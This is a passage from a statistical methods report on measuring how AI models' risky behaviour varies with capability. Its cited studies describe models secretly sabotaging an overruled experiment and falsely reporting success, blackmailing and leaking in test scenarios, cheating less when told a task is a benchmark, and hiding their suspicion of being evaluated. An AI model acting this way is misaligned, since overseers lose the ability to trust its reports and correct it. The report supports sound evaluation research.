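| B | X | 52 | 48 | 50 | 20% |
| C | X | 62 | 58 | 60 | 20% |
| D | Y | 38 | 42 | 40 | 40% |
| E | Y | 48 | 52 | 50 | 40% |
| F | Y | 58 | 62 | 60 | 40% |

The agentic and maths scores correlate at 0.89. Their first principal component is in effect their average, and it captures 94% of the variation, so most analysts would be happy to use it as the only measure of capability. But a regression of the rate of risky behaviour on this average has a slope of zero, which suggests that risky behaviour is unrelated to what the models can do.

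Adding the difference between the two scores as another predictor changes the result completely:

rate = 30 + 0 × average − 2.5 × (agentic score − maths score)

This equation predicts every rate exactly. The difference accounts for only 6% of the variation in benchmark scores but all of the variation in risky behaviour.

Leaving out the second dimension can also create a false slope. If the panel omits A and F, developer X's remaining models are more capable on average than developer Y's. The regression on the average score alone then has a slope of −1 percentage point per benchmark point and a correlation of −0.71. If the panel omits C and D instead, the slope is +1. The two-predictor equation fits both smaller panels perfectly, with a coefficient of zero for the average.

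In a real panel, an analyst could use the ECI and the gap between two narrower scores, such as software engineering and mathematics, as predictors. Using the two narrower scores instead would give less precise estimates of their individual effects, because they usually rise together. The estimated effect of the gap may still be noisy, since measurement error can make up much of a small difference.

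Even a precise estimate wouldn't explain the behaviour in this example, because every model from X has a gap of +4 and every model from Y has a gap of −4. X's lower rates could come from better agentic skills or from its safety training, and the regression can't separate the two. The component that Epoch AI found could cause the same difficulty, because it sharply divided Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst needs models from the same developer with different gaps. If X released a model that was better at maths than at agentic tasks and its rate stayed at 20%, the gap in skills would be an unlikely explanation for X's lower rates.

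## Checking that the measure means the same for every model

Two models with the same ECI score sit at the same point on the horizontal axis. But if one developer trained its model on problems much like the benchmarks and the other didn't, the first model is probably less capable than its score suggests.

Psychologists face this problem when they give one test to people who speak different languages or went to different schools. They want the test to have measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way for every group. William Meredith defined the condition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to language models:

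F(scores | capability, group) = F(scores | capability)

F is the probability distribution of the scores. The equation holds if knowing a model's group doesn't help predict its scores once its capability is known. If the equation doesn't hold, a difference in scores between two groups may not be a difference in capability.

### Levels of invariance

Analysts check the condition in steps, using the factor equation with a subscript for the group:

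score = intercept_g + loading_g × capability + error

The subscript g allows a benchmark's intercept and loading to differ between groups.

| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What the analyst can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural (same structure) | which benchmarks depend on which factor | only the general pattern of abilities |
| Metric (same loadings) | also how much a score rises per unit of capability | slopes within each group |
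| Scalar or strong (same intercepts) | also the score expected at a given capability | capability levels across groups, so also developer effects and a slope fitted to all models together |

Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of 40 and a loading of 10 for developer X, so a model with a capability of 2 scores 60. If developer Y has the same loading but an intercept of 45, an equally capable model from Y scores 65. An analyst who applies X's equation to both will estimate the capability of Y's model as 2.5. The estimate is half a unit too high for all of Y's models, so the differences among them are still correct. Equal loadings are therefore enough for comparing slopes within developers.

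Unequal loadings are a more serious problem. If Y has the same intercept as X but a loading of 5, Y's models with capabilities of 2 and 4 score 50 and 60, and the analyst estimates those capabilities as 1 and 2. The estimates cover half the true range, so any change in risky behaviour across that range looks twice as steep.

The usual test is confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fits the equation with the same loadings and intercepts for every group, then lets them differ, and checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. Meredith's full condition also requires the errors to have the same distribution in every group.

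### Differential item functioning

A single question shows differential item functioning if equally able test-takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In item response theory, this means that the question's difficulty or slope depends on the group:

P(correct) = σ(a_g(θ − b_g))

Suppose a question has a slope of 1 and a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If the question is one logit harder for another group of models, an equally able model from that group has a 27% chance.

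The ECI treats each benchmark much like a single question, so the same problem can affect a whole benchmark. For example, Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified was easier for Claude models than for other models of the same overall capability.

### Which groups matter

Developers are the most important groups to compare, because they train differently for both benchmarks and safety. Sühr and colleagues use MMLU to show how training choices affect a score. MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry, so training that improves a model's law results by 10 percentage points adds about 1.3 points to its overall score, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.2. The larger gain doesn't mean that the law training did more for general intelligence. Since developers fine-tune models on different data, Sühr and colleagues conclude that we can't take invariance between models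 for granted.

A battery of tests may overrate newer models because they have had more chances to see old test questions in training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain more on mathematics than on recalling facts, so a battery with a lot of mathematics favours them. A base model may know an answer but ignore the required format, and a scoring script will mark it wrong. A battery in English may also underrate a model trained mainly on Chinese text.

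### A five-point advantage

In this invented panel, developers X and Y have equally capable models, but Y trains its models to do well on the test battery, which raises their scores by 5 points. Y's models also behave riskily more often than X's, for reasons unrelated to capability.

| Model | Developer | True capability | Benchmark score | Risky behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 50 | 50 | 20% |
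| B | X | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| C | X | 70 | 70 | 20% |
| D | Y | 50 | 55 | 30% |
| E | Y | 60 | 65 | 30% |
| F | Y | 70 | 75 | 30% |

The slope against true capability is zero. Against the benchmark score it is +0.17 percentage points per point, with a correlation of +0.29. When two developers have the same number of models and the same spread of true capability, the false slope is

(gain × difference in rates / 4) / (variance of true capability + gain² / 4)

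The variance of the true capabilities here is 66.7, so the false slope is 12.5 / 72.9, or 0.17. As with Arena ratings, the false slope is larger when the models are closely matched. If the true capabilities were 58, 60 and 62, the variance would be 2.7, the false slope 1.4 and the correlation 0.84.

Adding a term for developer Y removes the false slope, because the gain shifts all of Y's models equally. But the comparison between the developers may still be unfair. If risky behaviour really falls as capability rises, Y's inflated scores will make its models look worse than they should, as contamination would.

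Whether an invariance test detects the inflation depends on how the inflation is spread across the benchmarks. Suppose the score is an average of five benchmarks with equal loadings. If Y trained for only one of them and gained 25 points on it, Y's models would score 20 points higher on that benchmark than their averages predict, and 5 points lower on each of the other four. That pattern is easy to see. If Y instead gained 5 points on all five, no analysis of those benchmarks could distinguish its models from more capable ones. The analyst would need results from a test that Y hadn't trained for.

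### What researchers have tested

The clearest failures come from giving models personality tests designed for people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had taken a 50-item questionnaire online. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but the models often agreed with both. The paper measures this agree bias on a scale from 0 for consistent answers to 4 for agreeing strongly with everything. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5.

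The researchers then gave a second questionnaire to models told to play various characters. People's answers to this questionnaire separate into five personality factors. None of the models produced that structure, so the questionnaire failed even the configural level. This result is weak evidence about capability tests, and the models are old, but it shows that a test can produce plausible scores without measuring what it was designed to measure.

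*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) proposes using psychometric methods instead of simple averages to rank models on the Hugging Face leaderboard of capability benchmarks. Federiakin notes that very long tests have almost no random error. That makes invariance more important, because a long benchmark can give a very precise score that is still biased towards one developer.

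In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) looked for differential item functioning between translations of the same questions. They ran about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and on MMLU questions in seven. Models do worse overall in some languages, so the difficulty scales for two languages aren't directly comparable. The researchers aligned the scales using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages, then checked whether each remaining question was still unusually hard or easy compared with its English version.

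On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions had shifted significantly. For these questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. The slopes, which correspond to loadings, were even less stable. On MGSM, agreement between languages on how the questions rank, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.526 for difficulty and only 0.185 for slope.

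Model rankings were much more stable. When the researchers chose half the questions using difficulties from one language, model rankings on those questions usually agreed closely with rankings on the full test in another language (median correlation 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for MMLU). So a total score can still be useful even when many of the questions have shifted. But Dhar and colleagues compared versions of a test rather than groups of models, and they used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

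Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did check for differences between developers, though with a questionnaire about models' habits. A factor analysis of answers from 25 models by 17 developers produced five factors. Contreras then repeated the analysis, leaving out each developer in turn, and between 90% and 100% of the retained questions stayed with their original factor. The exception was the factor for verbosity. Without OpenAI's four models, its loadings had a similarity of only 0.611 to the original ones, well below the 0.95 that Contreras required to call two sets equivalent.

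Even a test with a stable structure may not measure the right thing. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour.

None of these studies tests whether a capability battery is invariant across developers, so an analyst who needs that assumption has to check it in their own panel.

### When the behaviour test favours some models

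The vertical axis can have the same problem, because a scenario that provokes one model may not provoke another that is equally inclined to misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own results in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They invented scenarios, ran them on AI models and adjusted them to find interesting failures.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment, but its colleagues have decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced essential data with zeros and reported that the experiment had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did.

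The researchers developed this scenario mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that a low rate for another model may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario that would provoke it. This tuning can't fully explain the low rates, since Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly either. The researchers also say the samples are too small to rank the models. A model that never sabotages the experiment in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

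If designers tune their scenarios mostly on the newest models, those models' rates will be too high relative to the rest, which adds an upward slope to the regression. An analyst can check for this by refitting the line without the models used for tuning. Better still, the analyst can use scenarios that the designers finished before running any model in the panel. If the goal is to find each model's worst behaviour, the researchers need to search equally hard for every model.

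### Suspicion of testing

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

Some groups of models are more likely than others to suspect that they are being tested. In 60% of runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 0% to 10% for models from other developers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) observes that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models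 went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test will miss many in which it suspects one but doesn't say so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the regression only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing models' awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, which suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found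 that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

Two versions of a model can also react very differently to being told that a task is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it describes as tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the measured improvement between versions, from 23 to 46 percentage points.

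Suspicion of being tested can create a false slope even when every model reacts to it in the same way. Suppose every model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. A weaker model that suspects a test in 10% of runs then misbehaves in 28% of runs overall, and a stronger one that suspects a test in 90% of runs misbehaves in 12%. If the two models are 20 ECI points apart, the slope is −0.8 percentage points per ECI point, even though both misbehave equally often when they don't suspect a test.

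cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term evaluation invariance for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested that awareness of testing had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

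An analyst can get some of the missing information by running each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test. If the statement changes every model's rate by about the same number of percentage points, the slope stays the same. If the change is larger for more capable models, the slope depends on whether the models believe they are being tested, and may differ in real use. A small change is hard to interpret because the model may behave the same way when it knows it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test without the statement.

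### Checks for a small panel

A full invariance test needs more models than most panels contain. With ten benchmarks, it would have to estimate about ten loadings and ten intercepts for each developer, and a developer may have only three or four models in the panel. Simpler checks can still find the largest problems.

A good first check is to calculate each developer's average difference between actual and predicted scores on each benchmark. On the hard benchmark in the earlier ECI example, a model with a capability of 145 is predicted to score 38%. If one developer's models at that level average 50%, the benchmark is about 5 ECI points easier for them than for others. It helps to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope without that developer's models, which would otherwise pull the prediction towards their own scores.

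Some of these differences will be due to chance. If each score has noise of 5 percentage points, the average for three models has a standard error of about 3 points, so a difference of less than 6 could easily be noise. With 12 benchmarks and five developers there are 60 averages, and about three would seem significant at the 5% level even if the battery were perfectly fair.

The next check is to drop one benchmark at a time and recalculate both the capability scores and the regression. Suppose Y's advantage in the invented panel comes entirely from a 25-point gain on one of five benchmarks. Leaving out that benchmark lowers the false slope from 0.17 to zero, while leaving out any of the others raises it to 0.20. A slope that depends this much on one benchmark needs an explanation before anyone uses it.

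Analysts should also fit the line separately within each developer that has enough models. In the invented panel, both separate slopes are zero, so the slope in the combined data comes from differences between the developers. The comparison doesn't show whether those differences are in true capability or only in the scores. If developers have too few models for separate fits, analysts can leave out one developer at a time, as Contreras did, and see whether the benchmark loadings and the regression slope change.

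If only a few benchmarks seem to work differently for one developer's models, the analyst can assume partial invariance. This means giving those benchmarks a separate intercept for that developer while keeping the same loadings and intercepts across developers for the rest. The benchmarks with a separate intercept no longer affect how that developer's models compare with other developers' models, but they still help to rank its models against one another.

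Partial invariance depends on holding the right benchmarks fixed. If Y had trained for four of the five benchmarks, the fifth would look like the outlier, and an analyst who went by the majority would adjust the only fair test. Private benchmarks, or ones released after the models, are therefore the best to hold fixed.

An unusual result may also reflect a real strength. If a company's models are especially good at coding, giving them a separate intercept on coding tests removes that strength from their capability scores. This may make sense in a study of flattery, but in a study of sabotaged code it would remove the ability that matters most.

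## Fitting the regression when models are few and related

Once the capability scores are ready, the main difficulty is having few models to fit the regression to. A panel might contain 20 models, several of them successive versions from one company. Running more test episodes gives a more precise estimate of each model's rate of risky behaviour but doesn't increase the number of models.

### Counts instead of percentages

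Ordinary regression on the percentage of hazardous episodes ignores how many episodes each model had. It gives a model with 2 hazardous episodes out of 20 the same weight as one with 100 out of 1,000, although the standard error is about 7 percentage points for the first and 1 for the second. A straight line can also predict a rate below zero.

Logistic regression avoids both problems by modelling the counts and putting the line on the logit scale:

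hazardous episodes ~ Binomial(number of episodes, rate)

logit(rate) = a + b × capability

The slope b is now a change in log odds. If b is −0.05 per ECI point, a model that scores 20 points higher has e⁻¹, or 0.37, times the odds of misbehaving. That lowers a rate of 50% to 27%, and a rate of 5% to 1.9%.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues that odds are more informative than percentage points. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only about 1.2. This is a good reason to fit the line in logits. But both rises add four incidents per hundred episodes, so anyone estimating total harm should convert the results back to percentages.

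The binomial formula assumes that models with equal capability have exactly equal rates. Real models differ far more than that, a problem called overdispersion. A beta-binomial regression allows for it by letting each model's own rate vary around the line. The variance of a model's count becomes

n × rate × (1 − rate) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of episodes and ρ measures how much models of equal capability differ. With 1,000 episodes per model and a ρ of 0.1, the last factor is about 101, so the ordinary logistic regression would report a standard error about ten times too small. *Model Uncertainty in Latent Gaussian Models* tested the consequences on simulated data in which the predictors had no effect. With even moderate overdispersion, *Model Uncertainty in Latent Gaussian Models with Univariate Link Function* (2024) reports, binomial regression strongly favoured including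 the useless predictors.

The same formula shows why extra episodes soon stop helping. At a rate of 50% and a ρ of 0.1, models typically scatter around the line by 16.5 percentage points with 100 episodes each and by 15.9 with 1,000. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples, but from only 23 models. They are more confident in their results about what affects individual models than in their results about capability trends.

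Some scenarios also tempt every model more than other scenarios do. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) accounts for this by giving each model and each problem its own adjustment to the log odds. The adjustments for problems had a standard deviation of 1.07, enough to raise a 20% rate to 42% on a problem one standard deviation more tempting than average.

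A sabotage rate may describe 40 particular scenarios or all scenarios like them. Differences between scenarios widen the interval only in the second case, which is what most safety claims are about. *New Report*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, similarly separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on all similar questions has a wider interval because the benchmark is only a sample of them.

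### Models from the same developer

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal and compliance varied less within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes. A developer's fourth model therefore adds less information than the first model from a new developer.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for how much this matters. If every developer has M models, the true variance of the slope is larger than the ordinary estimate by a factor of

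1 + (M − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is roughly the correlation between the residuals of models from the same developer, multiplied by the correlation between their capability scores. Suppose five developers have four models each, and these correlations are 0.7 and 0.5. Then ρ is 0.35 and the factor is 2.05, so the 20 models provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

One solution is to keep the same line but calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which allow models from the same developer to be related but assume that developers are independent. These errors are unreliable when there are few developers, and usually make results look too certain. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) cites a common recommendation to apply a correction below 30 clusters. It used 22 clusters, a number of developers that panels of AI models rarely reach, and the correction raised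 a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

That correction, the wild cluster bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the slope fixed at zero and keep the residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each developer, and reverse the signs of all its residuals if the coin lands heads.
3. Add the residuals back to the predictions, refit the line and record its t-statistic (the slope divided by its standard error).
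4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated t-statistic is at least as large in magnitude as the real one.

One coin toss for each of six developers gives only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.03. No statistical method can get strong evidence from six developers without further assumptions.

A hierarchical model, also called a mixed-effects model, makes such assumptions. It adds two terms to the logistic equation:

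logit(rate) = a + b × capability + developer effect + model effect

The regression treats both effects as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the width of each curve from the data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes the same two effects in its analysis of models' answers.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends hierarchical models for AI evaluations, partly because they work better with little data. These models use partial pooling, which pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, most strongly when that developer has few models. If developer effects and model effects have equal variance, a developer with one model 20 points above the line gets an estimated effect of 10 points, while a developer with four models that average 20 points above the line gets 16. On an agent benchmark,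 *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters.

An analyst can also let the slope differ between developers, as *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) does for the effect of model size on accuracy. Three or four models per developer are rarely enough to estimate separate slopes well. In the small-sample simulations of *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026), separate intercepts produced most of the improvement in predictions, and separate slopes improved them further only when the true slopes differed. Separate intercepts with a shared slope are therefore a sensible default for a panel of AI models.

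### Error in the capability measure

Random error in the capability scores flattens the regression line. The highest-scoring models are partly those with lucky errors, so their true capability, and the behaviour that goes with it, is closer to the average than their scores suggest. For a straight line,

observed slope = true slope × reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences. If the true slope is −1.0 percentage point per capability point and the reliability is 0.8, the observed slope will be about −0.8. Dividing the observed slope by the reliability corrects it, but both ends of the confidence interval need the same correction. An interval from −1.5 to −0.1 becomes −1.9 to −0.1, so the correction doesn't strengthen the evidence for a slope. The formula is approximate for logistic regression.

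A measure's reliability also depends on how widely scores vary across the panel of models. The ECI's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 142.6 to 147.3, corresponds to a standard error of about 1.4 points. If every model had that much error, reliability would be 0.98 in a panel whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 0.78 if the standard deviation were 3.

Noise in the behaviour rates lowers the correlation too, though it leaves a straight line's slope unchanged on average:

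observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of capability × reliability of behaviour)

In Wang and colleagues' audit, the reliabilities were 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, but only 0.70 for the test of blackmail and leaking. These figures account only for variation between questions or scenarios.

Measurement error is more troublesome when capability is a control variable. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data in which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. An analyst might wrongly conclude that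 ice cream sales help predict swimming pool deaths even on equally hot days.

Measurement error in the capability score can also create a false developer effect. Suppose risky behaviour falls by 1 percentage point per capability point for every developer, and developer X's models are on average 20 points more capable than developer Y's. X's average rate is then 20 percentage points lower purely because of capability. If the score's reliability within each developer is 0.8, the regression estimates a slope of −0.8 and removes only 16 of those 20 points, so the other 4 look like the result of better safety training at X.

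A larger panel doesn't fix this, because it estimates the same biased quantity more precisely. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that, at a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 7% for 30 observations with strong correlations and 25% for 30,000 observations with much weaker ones. They also found that the false-positive rate was highest at moderate reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes the related claim that the bias itself first grows and then shrinks as the control becomes less reliable, and attributes that pattern to an artefact of the earlier analysis.

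A better remedy is to include the measurement error in the fit:

measured score ~ Normal(true capability, standard error)

The regression then uses the estimated true capability instead of the measured score. This corrects for random error of the stated size, but not for abilities that the measure leaves out.

### How little a small panel can show

The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation, r, is to convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

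z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models, Fisher's z is −0.47, with a standard error of 0.24. The 95% interval for z is −0.93 to −0.01, which corresponds to a correlation between −0.73 and −0.01, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. If the 21 models gave only as much information as 12 independent ones, because models from the same developer are similar, the interval for the correlation would be −0.81 to +0.18.

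A result from few models may be less precise than it looks. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how well 14 models identified the task a user wanted, and found that capability explained 43% of the variation between models on one set of tasks. The same formula gives an interval of about 4% to 77% for that share.

Small panels also miss real relationships. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 in four out of five studies (80% power) takes nearly 200 independent models. A result that isn't statistically significant in a panel of 20 is therefore little evidence about whether capability matters.

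### The July 2026 audit

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between their knowledge score and avoiding blackmail and leaks. Their audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, began with up to 22 models from nine developers. They gave every model the same 500 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions, along with 40 retail tasks and 100 decisions in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

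Resampling the models gave a 95% interval of −0.85 to +0.09 for this correlation, wider than the formula's. There is stronger evidence that it differs from the correlation between the knowledge score and success on the retail tasks, which was +0.60. Among the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and the difference stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 when the researchers left out any one developer's models. In this panel, models with higher knowledge scores tended to do better on the retail tasks but did not behave correspondingly better.

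The researchers then added 19 models in two stages. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.54 among the first six and +0.01 among the next 13. Across all 40 models it was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22. The estimated change from the original panel was +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data don't establish that the relationship weakened. The larger panel also isn't an independent replication, because it contains the original 21 models.

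Before collecting the second batch, the researchers predicted that the correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44. They also drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, keeping the original mix of developers in each set. The median correlation across these sets was −0.17, so the change in mix doesn't by itself explain the weaker result.

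The within-developer correlations varied widely. In the table, a positive number means a developer's more capable models were safer. The jailbreak results come from StrongREJECT's disguised forbidden requests.

| Developer | Models | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
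| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The individual figures are very noisy. With four models, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance about 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe both averages as near zero, but the +0.26 for jailbreaks is not much smaller than the +0.34 they found across all 41 models with jailbreak results.

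Differences between developers were large even after adjustment for the knowledge score. Epsilon-squared, which is roughly the share of variation that lies between groups after allowing for chance, was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for jailbreaks. At about the same knowledge score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. Abilities that the knowledge score missed may explain part of these gaps.

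The audit also shows that the apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but +0.02 across 18) could easily have arisen by chance. Among random sets of seven drawn from the 18 models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A strong correlation across seven models is therefore quite likely to be due to which models happened to be included.

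The scoring rule also mattered. R-Judge's headline F1 score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, above five of the 21 models tested. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76, while specificity, the share of harmless records correctly identified, correlated at only +0.16. An analyst could reach opposite conclusions about whether R-Judge measures capability by changing only the scoring rule.

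Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory, because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results. They ran each model only once per benchmark, and the blackmail and leaking scenarios are fictional. They had only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between their safety benchmarks and those scenarios. Their audit supports the claim that correlations across small panels of models are unstable more strongly than it supports any particular slope.

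### Pooled and within-developer slopes

A line through all the models can slope in the opposite direction from the lines within developers, an effect called Simpson's paradox. For one experiment, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed student data in which study hours correlated with grades at +0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each group. In this invented panel, risky behaviour rises with capability at both companies:

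| Model | Developer | Capability | Risky behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 40 | 40% |
| B | X | 50 | 45% |
| C | X | 60 | 50% |
| D | Y | 70 | 10% |
| E | Y | 80 | 15% |
| F | Y | 90 | 20% |

Within each developer, the slope is +0.5 percentage points per capability point. The slope between the two developers' averages is −1.0. The pooled slope is −0.66, which is the average of these two slopes weighted by the share of the variation in capability that lies within developers (23%) and between them (77%).

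The pooled slope describes the models on the market. Someone who knows a model's capability but not its developer would expect a lower rate from a stronger model. The within-developer slope is closer to what happens when one company makes its next model more capable. If X released a model with a capability of 70, the pooled line would predict a rate of 27%, and X's own line 55%.

Adding a developer effect as a random term doesn't fully separate the two slopes, because the standard hierarchical model assumes that developer effects are unrelated to capability. Here they are strongly related. The solution is to give each slope its own term:

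logit(rate) = a + b₁ × (capability − developer's average) + b₂ × developer's average + developer effect + model effect

The slope b₁ compares models within developers, and b₂ compares developers' averages. With only a few developers, b₂ will be very uncertain.

Even a within-developer slope may not show the effect of capability alone, since a company also changes its safety training between models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in generation 2.5 (scores of 1.94 and 1.71) but slightly less so in generation 3.0 (1.46 and 1.53). A slope fitted to generation 2.5 would have had the wrong sign for generation 3.0.

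### Narrow panels and release dates

Restricting a panel to leading models makes the estimates less certain. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 10 across a panel and correlates with a behaviour at −0.60. In a narrower panel with a standard deviation of 4, the same regression line and scatter around it give a correlation of −0.29. With the same number of models, the slope's standard error is two and a half times as large, and the capability measure is also less reliable. A weaker correlation among leading models is therefore not evidence that the relationship has changed.

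Release date is a confounder if newer models are more capable and also have better safety training. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found that misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, though agents' inaccurate reports about their own work became a larger share of the problems. Models, tools and users all changed over that period, so the whole fall can't be attributed to capability.

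Adding release date to the regression compares models of about the same age, but if date and capability correlate at 0.9, it more than doubles the standard error of the capability slope. Measurement error also shifts some of capability's effect onto the date. Suppose only capability affects behaviour, and the capability measure has a reliability of 0.9. The estimated effect of capability will then be about 63% of its true effect, and the estimated effect of date will be about a third of capability's true effect.

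The analyst should report the slope with and without the date as a covariate. If the two slopes differ greatly, the panel probably can't separate capability from other changes over time. Pairs of different-sized models from the same developer and period would provide better evidence.

### Curves and extrapolation

A few models at one end of the range can account for most of a regression's slope. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code and found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. But this correlation came mostly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models hardly changed. Misalignment may increase only above a threshold size instead of rising steadily, though there are too few large models to be sure.

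An analyst should plot the residuals against capability, refit the line leaving out each of the most extreme models in turn, and try at least one curve. With 20 models, a complicated curve will mostly fit noise. A curve is worth keeping only if it predicts the behaviour of models from a left-out developer better than the line does.

The choice of shape matters most when predicting beyond the strongest model in the panel. Suppose the rate of a behaviour rises from 5% at an ECI of 130 to 12% at 150. A straight line in percentages predicts 26% at 190, while a straight line in logits predicts 48%. If developers notice the behaviour and train against it, both predictions could be far too high. We can't tell from data on models between 130 and 150 which forecast is best.

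Even with the right shape, forecasts become less certain further from the middle of the data. For a straight line in percentages, the standard error for a new model is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (distance from average capability)² / (n × variance of capability))

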